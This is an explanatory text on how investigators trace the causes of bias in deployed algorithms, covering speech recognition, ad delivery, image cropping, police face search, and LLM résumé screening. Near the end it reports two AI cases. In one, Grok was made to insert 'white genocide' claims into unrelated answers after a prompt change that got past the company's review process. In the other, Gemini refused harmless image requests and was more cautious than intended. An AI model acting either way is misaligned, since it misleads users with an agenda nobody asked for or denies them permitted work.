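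The investigator then has to ask whether an easy test was available at the time. The group and lighting to test are easy to identify after a failure, but the team had many combinations to choose from beforehand, so it is fairer to judge the team by what earlier failures and published tests had already made obvious. HP's webcams had failed to detect some dark-skinned faces in 2009, so a company releasing a camera product after that had reason to test it on people with dark skin, which would have taken a few volunteers and an afternoon. After *Gender Shades* appeared in February 2018, a company selling face analysis could also have copied its method, which used photos of politicians.

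Sometimes records show that the company did run a suitable test. Raji and colleagues mention a facial recognition trial by New York's transport authority that reportedly had a 100% error rate, but the programme went ahead. More testing would not have prevented that decision, so an investigator would need to find out who saw the result and why they continued.

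## Experiments on deployed systems from outside

People outside a company rarely see its training data or test plans, but they can often choose what goes into its product. That can be enough to test rival explanations, by collecting inputs for which they predict different outputs. For example, if a speech program makes more errors with Black speakers because of their choice of words, the racial gap should disappear when everyone says the same words.

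### Identical phrases in speech recognition

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, ran recorded interviews through speech-to-text programs from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They used 2,141 snippets from 73 Black speakers and the same number from 42 white speakers, matching the two sets on age, sex and length. They then compared each program's transcript with a human one, using the word error rate:

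$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of wrong, missing and added words, and $N$ is the number of words the person said. The rate averaged 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. It was above 0.5, a level that makes a transcript close to useless, for 23% of snippets from Black speakers and 1.6% of snippets from white speakers.

A speech program of this kind has an acoustic model, which matches sounds to possible words, and a language model, which estimates how likely words are to follow one another. Many of the Black speakers used African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and pronunciation. They might have used words missing from the programs' vocabularies, grammar to which the language models gave a low probability, or pronunciations that the acoustic models had not learned.

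To check vocabulary, the researchers listed every word that each program had produced in any transcript. Google's list covered 98.7% of the words the Black speakers said and 98.6% of the words the white speakers said, so missing words could not explain the gap.

The researchers had no access to the commercial language models, so they checked grammar with three public ones. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of reasonable ways to continue a sentence, so lower perplexity means the text is easier to predict. With GPT-2, perplexity was 45 for the Black speakers and 55 for the white speakers. GPT-2 was worse at predicting the dialect's grammar, with a perplexity of 305 for "he a pastor" compared with 67 for "he's a pastor". But the Black speakers in these interviews used fewer different words, which made their speech easier to predict overall.

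The most informative comparison used 206 short phrases, each spoken by both a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same sex and similar age. Because the words were identical, neither vocabulary nor grammar can explain a difference.

| Program | Word error rate, Black speakers | Word error rate, white speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 28% | 12% |
| IBM | 21% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 8% |
| Google | 17% | 11% |
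| Microsoft | 13% | 7% |

The average error rate was about twice as high for Black speakers, similar to the ratio in the full interviews, but the gap shrank from 16 percentage points to about 10. Short, common phrases are easier to transcribe whoever is speaking, so the smaller gap doesn't show that grammar caused the other 6 or so points, though grammar could still matter in longer speech.

Koenecke and colleagues conclude that the acoustic models were mainly responsible, probably because the companies had trained them on too little speech by Black people. The comparison supports the conclusion about the acoustic models much more directly than the one about training data, since the researchers saw none of the training audio.

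Differences in the recordings also complicate the comparison. All the white speakers lived in California and all the Black speakers in the eastern United States, and interviewers in one town, Princeville in North Carolina, had used cassette tape. Tape can't explain the whole gap, because the median error was also high in Washington, DC (0.31), where interviewers recorded digitally. In Rochester, New York, where the Black speakers used few features of the dialect, the median was 0.20, close to the Californian figures of 0.15 and 0.18. But *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance* (2024) found that recording practices affected accuracy on the same collection of Black speakers' interviews. Matching the words does not remove this effect, because the matched phrases come from the same recordings.

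*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) avoided part of this problem by using recordings of speakers from one region, the Pacific Northwest, and again linked errors to pronunciation. Grammar seems to contribute too. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) cites work that traced some errors to the dialect's habitual "be", as in "he be working". The paper also reports that OpenAI's speech model Whisper is more accurate for North American accents than for British or Australian ones, and for native speakers than for non-native speakers.

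*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with companies' disclosures, classifies the racial gap in speech recognition as undisclosed by the five companies both before and after the 2020 study. After publication, the companies could hardly claim they were unaware of the gap. But a company can work on a problem without mentioning it in public, so silence is weak evidence that it knowingly tolerated the problem.

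### The price of reaching women

A speech program's output depends only on the recording, but who sees an online advertisement also depends on other users and advertisers, so a gap in who sees it has more possible causes. In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and maths. The website ran an ad on Facebook in 191 countries and asked for it to be shown to both men and women over 18. Facebook showed it about 28% more often to men than to women overall, and 45% more often among people aged 35 to 44.

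Women who saw the ad clicked on it 0.167% of the time, compared with 0.131% for men. This is evidence against the explanation that Facebook's software, which favours ads that people are likely to click, had learned that women ignored the ad. Women also used the site more than men did, so they were not scarce there.

The click rates are not conclusive, because Facebook may have shown the ad only to the few women it rated as most likely to click, who would click more often than women in general. Lambrecht and Tucker also asked 152 Americans how likely they would be to click, and men and women gave almost the same answers. This makes the click explanation less plausible, at least in the United States.

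The software might also have learned local sexism from earlier campaigns, in which case the gap should be wider in countries where women have fewer opportunities. The researchers compared countries above and below the median on four World Bank measures, covering women's employment, primary and secondary education, and legal and social equality. None was significantly related to the gap in how many men and women the ad reached.

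This test could have missed a moderate effect. Only 42 countries had a score for legal and social equality, and the researchers put all the others in the lower group. When they counted how often the ad appeared, instead of how many people saw it, two measures did matter. The gap was wider in countries where more women worked and narrower where more girls went to secondary school. This pattern is hard to explain as a simple effect of sexism.

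The remaining possible explanation was price. Facebook auctioned each opportunity to show an ad, and in most countries the website bid at most 20 cents per click. Facebook's suggested bids were about 5 cents higher for women on average, with the largest difference at ages 25 to 44.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women open a page, and other advertisers outbid the website for 40 of the men and 55 of the women. The website's careers ad then reaches 60 men and 45 women, a third more men, although nobody has made a decision about women in science. Losing the more expensive auctions would also explain why the website paid almost exactly the same per click for both sexes, about 12.1 cents. At a separate online retailer, women who clicked on its ads were more likely than men to put something in their basket, which may be why other advertisers bid more for women.

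Lambrecht and Tucker call this evidence "suggestive rather than conclusive", because they never saw the auctions. The ad also reached more men on Google's advertising network, Twitter and Instagram. On Instagram, men clicked more than twice as often as women, so user behaviour may have contributed there. When the researchers tried to correct the imbalance with an ad aimed only at women, Facebook rejected it under its rule against excluding either sex from job advertising.

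Ad prices alone cannot explain the gender gaps in who sees job ads on Facebook. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) ran ads for different jobs with the same target audience. An ad for lumber work reached an audience that was 90% male, and one for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% female. If the only cause were that women cost more to reach, both ads should have reached mostly men.

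The researchers then made the pictures in some ads almost transparent, so that people saw a blank space but software could still analyse the image. The gap remained much the same. Viewers could not have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have used the pictures to decide who saw the ads. It may have learned to do so from how earlier users responded to similar pictures.

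### Twitter's image cropping

In September 2020, Twitter users accused the site of cropping Black people out of photo previews. When a large picture contained a Black face and a white face, the preview often seemed to show the white one. Twitter replied that it had tested the software for bias before release and found none, but that it needed to do more analysis given these examples.

The software predicted how likely people were to look at each point in a picture, a quantity called saliency, and cropped the picture around the point with the highest score. Twitter had trained it on public data recording where people looked in photos.

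In *Image Cropping on Twitter*, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) measured the effect from inside the company, but their method needed only photos and the model's scores, and they published the code. They put two celebrities' photos side by side and recorded which one contained the top-scoring point, repeating this 10,000 times for each pairing of groups. When a white woman was paired with a Black man, the top-scoring point was in the woman's photo 63.5% of the time. The model strongly favoured women over men, and favoured white people over Black people less strongly.

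The stated margin of error of one percentage point covers the random choice of pairs but not the choice of photos. Only 213 of the photos showed white women, so another collection could have given a noticeably different result.

The researchers next scored each photo on its own and compared the two top scores. If the faces alone caused the preferences, putting them in a joint picture should make no difference. The preference for women remained, but the preference for white men over Black men reversed, and the preference for white women over Black women shrank. The racial gap therefore depended partly on the rest of the picture.

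Contrast could explain this, because most of the photos had dark backgrounds, which make light skin stand out. A Twitter user had earlier run 92 trials with faces on a white background, and there the software favoured Black people. Yee and colleagues still describe the explanation as speculative, and they argue that contrast would not excuse the disparity. Testing the explanation properly would require changing the background behind the same faces.

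They also identified a design choice that made small differences in score matter more. If two faces score 0.51 and 0.50, the software always crops to the first, so the second person is missing from every preview of the picture. Choosing at random between points with nearly equal scores would have spread the exclusions between them, even with the same model and training data.

Users had also accused Twitter of cropping photos to women's bodies. In a check of 100 photos of each sex, at most three crops per sex missed the head, and those centred on things such as the numbers on sports jerseys. The sample was small and consisted of celebrities, so it is better evidence against a frequent fault than a rare one.

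Yee and colleagues recommended that Twitter stop cropping by saliency, and in May 2021 Twitter began showing ordinary photos uncropped in its phone apps. That summer it offered prizes to outsiders who found further biases in the model. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, altered artificial faces and found that making them younger, slimmer or lighter-skinned tended to raise their saliency scores. None of this work established whether the eye-tracking records favoured white faces, or why Twitter's pre-release test had missed the problem.

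### A health score trained on costs

For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had better access than most outsiders. A hospital gave them records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, including scores from a commercial program that selected people for extra care. They also knew what the program's maker had trained it to predict, though they had no contact with the company until they had finished.

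Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the extra care automatically. At that score, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help.

The program predicted patients' medical costs for the next year and did not use race as an input. If under-representation had made its predictions less accurate for Black patients, their actual costs should have differed from the predictions. They did not differ by much. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 the next year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

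The program predicted costs well for both Black and white patients, but costs were a poor measure of health. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so accurate cost predictions underestimated how ill Black patients were.

To test this explanation, the researchers trained three new models on the same patients and inputs, changing only the label (the outcome each model learned to predict). The table shows what each model's top 3% of patients accounted for.

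| What the model predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients but made the model somewhat worse at identifying the most expensive cases. The maker then repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A label that combined health with costs cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

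Changing only the suspected cause removed most of the effect, which is unusually strong evidence of where the error came from. The skewed label was also used as the correct answer in testing, so the maker would have found almost no gap if it had compared accuracy by race.

The evidence about the people involved is much weaker. The Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used programs by how well they predicted costs, so choosing cost as the label followed an industry habit. The choice can be explained without a hostile plan at one company, but that doesn't show whether anyone there had noticed the effect. Obermeyer and colleagues also list several reasons why Black patients' costs might be lower, including transport, distrust of hospitals and discrimination by doctors. Prejudice may therefore have shaped the costs before the maker collected any data.

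Doctors reviewed many of the software's suggestions but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who entered the care programme, and random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%. The researchers and the software's maker planned to build a better label into a later version. The study is now a standard teaching example, and Stoyanovich and Wood assign the full paper in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

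### Language models that screen job applicants

Employers can now ask a language model to score job applications, which makes matched-pair tests quick to run. In a 2003 field test, Bertrand and Mullainathan had to send résumés to real employers, who called back applicants with typically white names 50% more often than those with typically Black names. With a language model, an investigator can change the name on thousands of résumés and compare the scores in an afternoon.

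Results so far differ. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested models that rank résumés by similarity to a job description, and found that they favoured white-associated names in 85% of the tests. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five chat models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones. The researchers estimated that such differences could change the chance of being hired by one to three percentage points.

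*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found that models favored Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Simple instructions to avoid bias seemed to work until the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an order to accept only the top 10%. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%. The models also responded to indirect clues, such as an applicant's college.

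Some models prefer Black applicants, which is hard to explain if the only problem is that they saw too few good résumés from Black applicants. Companies train chat models to avoid prejudice, and that training may overcorrect in some settings while associations learned from the web dominate in others. A name swap can't separate these influences because it measures only their combined effect. Comparing a model before and after its anti-bias training would be more informative, but outsiders can seldom get both versions. All these tests used models that companies have since replaced, so the results are a poor guide to what an employer's current software does.

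As with the search-box screenshots, some pairs will differ by chance. Suppose a model invites only the white-named applicant in 60 of 1,000 pairs, only the Black-named applicant in 30, and treats both alike in the rest. If the name had no effect, the two kinds of disagreement should be about equally common, and a split at least as uneven as 60 to 30 would occur only about once in 500 such tests. The total number of disagreements would be weak evidence that the name matters, since a model that answered erratically could produce 45 of each.

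Changing a name also tests only one aspect of race. Kusner and Loftus (2020) point out in *The long road to fairer algorithms* that few other aspects are as easy to change, so these experiments can underestimate discrimination. Like Themis, name swaps also miss discrimination through proxies, such as membership in a Black professional association.

### The Essex police cameras

In 2026 Essex Police paused its use of live facial recognition, in which cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. University of Cambridge academics had tested the system for the force by having 188 actors walk past cameras on police vans in Chelmsford. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the system correctly identified about half of the people on the watchlist. It was significantly more likely to identify Black participants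 than other participants, and it identified men more often than women.

Four of the six people the cameras misidentified were Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the participants. If race made no difference, four or more of the six would be Black about 4% of the time. Three or more would be Black about 17% of the time, so the statistical evidence of a racial difference in false matches depends on one person. The evidence about correct identifications is stronger. A separate test by the National Physical Laboratory also found the highest rate of correct matches for Black men and the lowest for white men, though that difference was not statistically significant.

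This pattern fits poorly with simple under-representation. A system trained on too few Black faces should miss more Black people on the watchlist and falsely match more Black people who are not on it, but the Essex system missed fewer. Wilding and Booth mention the opposite possibility, that the developers overtrained the system on Black faces. That could explain the correct identifications, but a system better at telling Black faces apart should also have made fewer false matches.

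Both results make sense if the system gives higher similarity scores to any two photos of Black people, whether or not they show the same person. In the earlier bell-curve example, raising one group's scores for pairs of strangers by 0.3 standard deviations tripled its false matches. Suppose the threshold in that example is also the average score for two photos of the same person, so that the system identifies half of the people on the watchlist. Raising those scores by 0.3 standard deviations too increases the group's correct identifications:

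| | Correct identifications | False matches |
|---|---|---|
| Other groups | 50% | 1 in 9,300 |
| Group with higher scores | 62% | 1 in 3,000 |

For the group with higher scores, this is the same as using a lower threshold. It would also explain why experts told Wilding and Booth that changing the settings might fix the problem.

The reason for the higher scores would still be unknown. Lighting or the cameras could be responsible, and so could a more complicated kind of under-representation. A network trained on few Black faces may treat them all as similar, which would raise the scores for strangers and perhaps for photos of the same person. The test is better evidence against the simple explanation than for any particular alternative.

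To go further, investigators would need the similarity scores as well as the alerts. They could then adjust each group's threshold until the false match rates were equal, and compare the rates of correct identification. If those rates were also equal, the system would distinguish people equally well in both groups, and only the placement of the threshold would differ. If the rate were lower for Black participants, the system would be worse at telling Black people apart. Six false matches are far too few for this analysis, but the investigators could compare stored footage with many thousands of other faces.

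They would also need to know who was on the watchlist because, as in Grother's example, a group with more people on it has more chances of a false match. For the same reason, results from a short watchlist don't carry over to searches of the UK's Police National Database, which holds millions of photos.

Essex Police itself commissioned the test, and it stopped using the cameras while it reviewed the results with the software's supplier. That conduct does not fit a force knowingly tolerating discriminatory errors. The force has since said that it has revised its procedures and is confident it can start using the cameras again.

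### Arrest advertisements and the question of fault

Experiments like these can establish that a characteristic changes the output, and sometimes which component is responsible. They seldom show who knew about the effect or whether anyone intended it. Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard, said so in one of the earliest such studies.

A Google search for Latanya Sweeney's name brought up an ad that read "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?". The advertiser, Instant Checkmate, sells public records and had no arrest record for her. In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, Sweeney (2013) then searched for 2,184 full names of real people whose first names were typical of either Black or white Americans. On the news site Reuters.com, which carried ads supplied by Google, a Black-identifying name was 25% more likely than a white-identifying name to bring up an ad suggesting an arrest. Such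 a result would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand.

The gap between some names was much wider. The word "arrest" appeared in 81% to 86% of the company's ads for people called DeShawn, Darnell or Jermaine, and in 23% to 29% of those for people called Geoffrey, Jill or Emma. Dustin, a mostly white name, was an exception at 81%. Actual arrests did not account for the pattern. The company had arrest records for three women called Jill whose names brought up neutral ads.

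Sweeney considered two main explanations. Instant Checkmate might have supplied more arrest ads for Black-identifying names, or it might have supplied the same set of ads for every name and the public might have clicked on the arrest ads more often when the name sounded Black. Those clicks could have produced the disparity because Google's software gave every version of an ad an equal chance at first, then increasingly showed the version that attracted the most clicks.

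Suppose that, for Black-identifying names, the arrest ad gets 12 clicks per 1,000 views and the neutral one gets 10, and that these figures are reversed for white-identifying names. The software would gradually start showing the arrest ad mostly with Black-identifying names, even though nobody at either company had written a rule about race. A person searching would see the same thing if Instant Checkmate had deliberately supplied the arrest ad only for those names.

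The company's founders told Sweeney that they had given Google the same ad text for groups of last names, not first names. If true, this makes the public's clicks a more likely cause, but the founders had an obvious interest in the answer. Sweeney asked whether the company, Google or society was at fault, but wrote that answering was beyond the scope of the study.

An outsider could have narrowed the question by buying ads, supplying the same two texts for Black-identifying and white-identifying names, and recording how often each text appeared for each group. If the groups differed in the first few minutes, before many people had clicked, that would suggest a cause other than clicks, whereas a difference that grew as clicks accumulated would suggest that the public's clicks were causing it. But this would show only how Google's software could behave, not what Instant Checkmate had supplied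 in 2012.

The company's original orders and Google's click records could settle that. They might not show whether an employee had noticed the pattern before Sweeney did and let it continue. An investigator would need something like a dated complaint or an internal message to establish that.

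## Incident records, internal documents and change histories

Companies and governments seldom publish the messages, test reports and decisions behind a failure. Some come out through leaks, freedom of information requests, parliamentary questions or a company's own explanation after a scandal. These records can show when someone learned of an error gap, what that person decided, and what changed just before the system went wrong. They need careful reading because the people who write them often care how events will look, and outsiders rarely get the whole file.

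### Face searches on the Police National Database

British police can search about 19 million photos of people in custody on the Police National Database. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera, and the software lists people whose photos pass a similarity threshold. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of this software for the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. The testers used photos of 401 actors, extras and police cadets, and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photos, with roughly equal numbers of men and women from three ethnic groups.

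The table shows how often the software found people who were in the database, and the false positive identification rate for people who were not.

| Threshold | Right person found | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
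| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

When the software wrongly returns a stranger, that stranger is the one who might become a suspect, and is usually from the same group as the person searched for. The 9.9% figure therefore does not mean that the software mistook one Black woman in ten for a criminal.

Newspapers quoted the rates for a threshold of 0.80, but police may have used a lower one. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that the Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council refused to disclose the setting. However, the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test says that at the setting police used, the software found the right person in over 99% of searches where that person was in the database. In the table, only thresholds of 0.80 or below come close to that figure, so 9.9% may be the lowest rate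 for Black women that fits the Home Office's description.

The threshold also affects how unequal the software looks. At 0.80, the rate for Black women was almost 100 times the rate for white women, a difference of about 10 percentage points. At 0.70, it was only about five times as high, but the difference was 57 percentage points. An official who wanted to play down the problem could quote the smaller ratio, even though the lower threshold is worse for everyone.

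The real database is about 100 times larger than the test one, which gives the software more chances to find a lookalike. It probably also has many more white faces than Black ones. In the arrest figures that the testers used, white women outnumber Black women by 13 to one. If the custody photos have similar proportions, and people are mostly confused with others from their own group, the hundredfold ratio at 0.80 would shrink to about eightfold. So the test is strong evidence that the software treats faces differently, but weaker evidence of how many people in each group police have wrongly considered as suspects.

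### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

Wilding and Boffey obtained documents of the police chiefs' council showing that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, which the table alone could not show. The council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The following month, the council reversed the order after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

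In the documents, the council acknowledged that the higher threshold "significantly reduces the impact of bias" but reported a serious loss of operational effectiveness. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". This is unusually complete evidence of knowing tolerance. The people responsible knew of the gap, tried a way to reduce it, and recorded that they gave it up because they were losing leads. Nothing in the quoted passages suggests that anyone wanted more Black women on the lists.

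Whether this was a good reason depends on how many of the lost leads were correct. On the test photos, even the strictest threshold found 91.9% of the people who were in the database. If it did as well on police photos, where it produced matches in only 14 of every 100 searches, then at most about 15 of the 100 people searched for were in the database. The lower threshold produced matches in 56 of every 100 searches, so at least about 41 of those lists would not have included the person being searched for.

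Police photos are often much worse than the test photos, though. A blurred picture of the right person may get a low score, and the testers acknowledged that the threshold might need adjusting for image quality. Some of the lost leads were therefore probably correct. Wilding and Boffey quote the forces' complaints but give no count of correct matches, which an investigator would need to judge the trade-off.

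The police also had other protections. A trained operator and an investigating officer must each look at a possible match, and the council reissued its guidance after learning of the bias. DESIblitz quoted the council's lead for the database as saying that the council had not taken the decision lightly and had made it to protect the public. A person can knowingly tolerate a bias while regretting it and taking some precautions.

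### Who knew, and when

Different people learned of the bias at different times, so "the authorities knew" is too vague to be useful. Wilding and Boffey report some of the dates. The policing minister, Jones, gave several others in *Police* (2026), a written answer to a parliamentary question.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Home Office tests find more false positives for women and differences between racial groups |
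| Winter 2023 | The Home Office commissions independent tests |
| March 2024 | The laboratory gives the Home Office draft findings of possible bias |
| September 2024 | Police chiefs learn of the bias and order a higher threshold |
| October 2024 | Police chiefs reverse the order; Home Office ministers learn of the bias |
| April 2025 | The laboratory delivers its final report |
| Late November 2025 | The data protection regulator learns of the bias |
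| 4 December 2025 | The Home Office publishes the report |

The 2022 tests followed a software upgrade and also found seven times as many correct matches as before. The Home Office therefore had some warning at least a year before it commissioned the independent tests, though it may not have known how large the gap was. By then, police had been able to search faces on the database for about eight years.

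Six months passed between the draft findings and the warning to police chiefs. Jones said that in that time officials had explored the findings with the laboratory and discussed risks with policing experts. Both this account and the dates are consistent with sensible checking of a draft or a slow response to an awkward result.

The order of events in October 2024 also matters, but Jones gave only the month, not the day. If ministers heard about the bias before the police chiefs lowered the threshold again, they had a chance to object, whereas afterwards they would have had to overturn a decision that forces had just fought for.

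According to the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the Information Commissioner's Office learned of the problem the week before its statement of 5 December, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Its deputy commissioner called this disappointing. The Guardian's *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025) quotes the elected police commissioners as complaining that nobody had told the affected communities about the known failures. Keeping quiet for more than a year does not show that those who tolerated the failures intended them, but it does undermine any defence that the public had accepted the risk, since the public had not heard of it.

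### What inspectors and officials did in 2026

The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to find out whether the bias had harmed anyone. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), by CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, summarises what the inspectors reported that November. They found that officers had sometimes relied too heavily on possible matches without enough checks, that police had not always recorded their searches, and that the software was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

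These findings weaken the main argument for accepting the lower threshold, which was that trained people would catch the software's mistakes. They also make it less reassuring that, according to the police chiefs' documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. A force that doesn't record a search may be unable to connect it with a later arrest, and a count of arrests would leave out people whom officers questioned and released.

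CaraComp reports 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. That is about 24,300 searches a month, close to the 25,000 that the Home Office reports for the Police National Database. If these are mostly the same searches, police are very unlikely to have used the stricter setting for much of that year, because only 14% of searches at that setting had returned matches. The calculation is rough, but it uses ordinary activity records to infer something that officials have declined to disclose.

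The ICO audited several police forces. Its *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) described both good practice and areas for improvement, and noted that Essex Police had paused its live cameras before the auditors came. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that the regulator's August findings showed mixed compliance with data protection law. In November, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) announced government plans for legislation and an independent oversight body.

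The Home Office has also bought replacement software, which it expected police to start using in 2026. Its *Summary* (2025) of tests on that software reports that at some settings accuracy is high and does not differ significantly between groups. A real difference can fail to reach statistical significance when few people are tested. In the test of the old software, the differences at a threshold of 0.85 were not significant either, although 1.2% of searches for Black women returned a stranger and almost none of those for white people did. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women. If errors depend mainly on the person, finding no errors among 60 people rules out only error rates above about 5%.

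Buying new software is nevertheless evidence about motive. An organisation that wanted the gap would have little reason to pay for its removal.

### The passport photo checker

The police kept using a system after learning that it had a gap, while the UK's Passport Office learned of a gap in its own system before releasing it. Since 2016 the office's website has used software to check whether applicants' photos meet the rules, and the software has trouble with very light and very dark skin. The BBC's *Passport facial recognition checks fail to work with dark skin* describes a case in which the software mistook a young Black man's lips for an open mouth and the website rejected his photo.

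In reply to a freedom of information request, the government said that it had carried out user research with a wide range of ethnic groups and that people with very light or very dark skin had found it hard to provide an acceptable photo. It added that "the overall performance was judged sufficient to deploy". Testing had therefore found the problem, and the government decided to deploy anyway. An outsider who saw only such rejections might reasonably suspect under-testing instead.

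"Overall performance" can hide a high error rate in a small group. Suppose 5% of applicants have very light or very dark skin, and the software wrongly rejects a quarter of their photos and 2% of everyone else's. The overall rate of wrong rejections is 3.15%, which may well look good enough. But the officials knew from the same research which people were having difficulty, so the average alone could not have misled them.

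The decision may still have been defensible. Applicants could override the automated check, so a wrong rejection did not have to end an application, and an online service may have been easier than the alternative even for people who had to override it. The government's reply shows that somebody knew about the gap and went ahead. It doesn't include the size of the gap in the trials, who made the judgement, or any sign that officials compared these options, so it is unclear how carefully they thought about the decision.

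The problem affected people with very light skin as well as Black applicants, so hostility towards Black applicants is a poor explanation. A simpler explanation is that the software handles very dark and very light faces poorly, which could be due to the training photos, the way the software adjusts contrast, or both.

The later history makes the Passport Office look worse. Biometric Update's *UK still to apply updates to ‘biased’ biometric passport scanning software* follows up New Scientist's reporting, which exposed the problem in 2019. In February 2020 the Passport Office confirmed that its supplier had addressed the problem in an update. About a year later the office confirmed that it had still not installed the update.

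In 2016, officials could have argued that the only alternative was to have no automatic check, but that argument was much weaker by 2020. Staff have to test an update before installing it, because new software can introduce errors, and the pandemic may have taken up their time. But no published document gives the reason for the delay, unlike in the police case. Officials may have decided to put other work first, or nobody may have been responsible for the update. Both count as knowing tolerance, but an investigator who wants to prevent a repetition would treat them differently, because the first may require overruling whoever made the decision and the second requires assigning the task to someone.

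### Grok's instructions about South Africa

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball, video games or a streaming service. The phrase refers to an allegation that Black South Africans are exterminating the white minority, which the country's government strongly denies. According to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2025), the computer scientist Jen Golbeck gave Grok a photo from a dog show, asked whether it was true, and got a reply about attacks on white farmers.

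Golbeck inferred that someone had written the answer into the system. Chatbots normally vary their answers, but Grok kept making nearly the same points whatever the question. A bias from training text would more plausibly have shown up in answers to questions about South Africa or race than in answers to questions about dogs. The behavior also started suddenly, which suggested a recent change.

xAI then confirmed most of this. It said that at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May an employee had changed Grok's prompt, the standing instructions that the system adds to users' questions. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and the company called it unauthorised. In Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI is quoted as acknowledging that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes.

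A time as exact as 3:15 a.m. probably comes from a change history. Software teams usually keep every version of their code and instructions, along with the account that made each change, the time, and the names of any reviewers. An investigator can use these versions to test whether a change caused the replies about South Africa, without knowing what was in the training data. She can restore the earlier instructions, put the same hundred unrelated questions to both versions, and count the replies that mention South Africa. If none do with the old instructions and 80 do with the new ones, the change caused those replies.

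The change history can't show why the instruction was added. Someone wrote it deliberately, but they may have wanted to spread the allegation, to settle what Grok should answer when people asked about it, or to embarrass the company. Golbeck suspected that the author had also made a mistake that caused the answer to appear much more often than planned. If so, the author intended the political content but not its appearance in replies about baseball.

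Musk had repeatedly claimed that white South Africans were being persecuted, and reporters noted the resemblance. This shows that the instruction matched the owner's opinions, but not that he knew of it. An employee might have acted alone, hoped to please him, or followed someone's request. xAI announced that it had conducted a thorough investigation, but gave no motive. Blaming an unauthorised employee is also the explanation least damaging to a company, so the claim that the change was unauthorised needs support from the log and the messages around it.

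In February 2025, Grok had received an instruction to suppress criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, attributed it to an employee who had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation. By May, the company had known for three months that one person could alter Grok's instructions. It may have introduced or tightened its review process in response, only for someone to bypass it, or it may have left the weakness largely alone. Knowing when xAI set up the review, and who had permission to bypass it, would distinguish the two explanations.

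After the incident, xAI promised to publish its prompts and to prevent employees from changing them without review. Publication lets outsiders compare versions, if the published text is the one the system uses. It would not reveal a change made elsewhere, such as in the training examples.

### Gemini's historical images

Deliberate instructions can also produce an outcome nobody wanted. In February 2024, users asked Google's chatbot Gemini for pictures of German soldiers from 1943, and some of the results showed Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Gemini also refused some requests for pictures of white people. Google stopped it from generating images of people.

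In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave two causes of the errors. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people, but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended, and treated harmless requests as sensitive.

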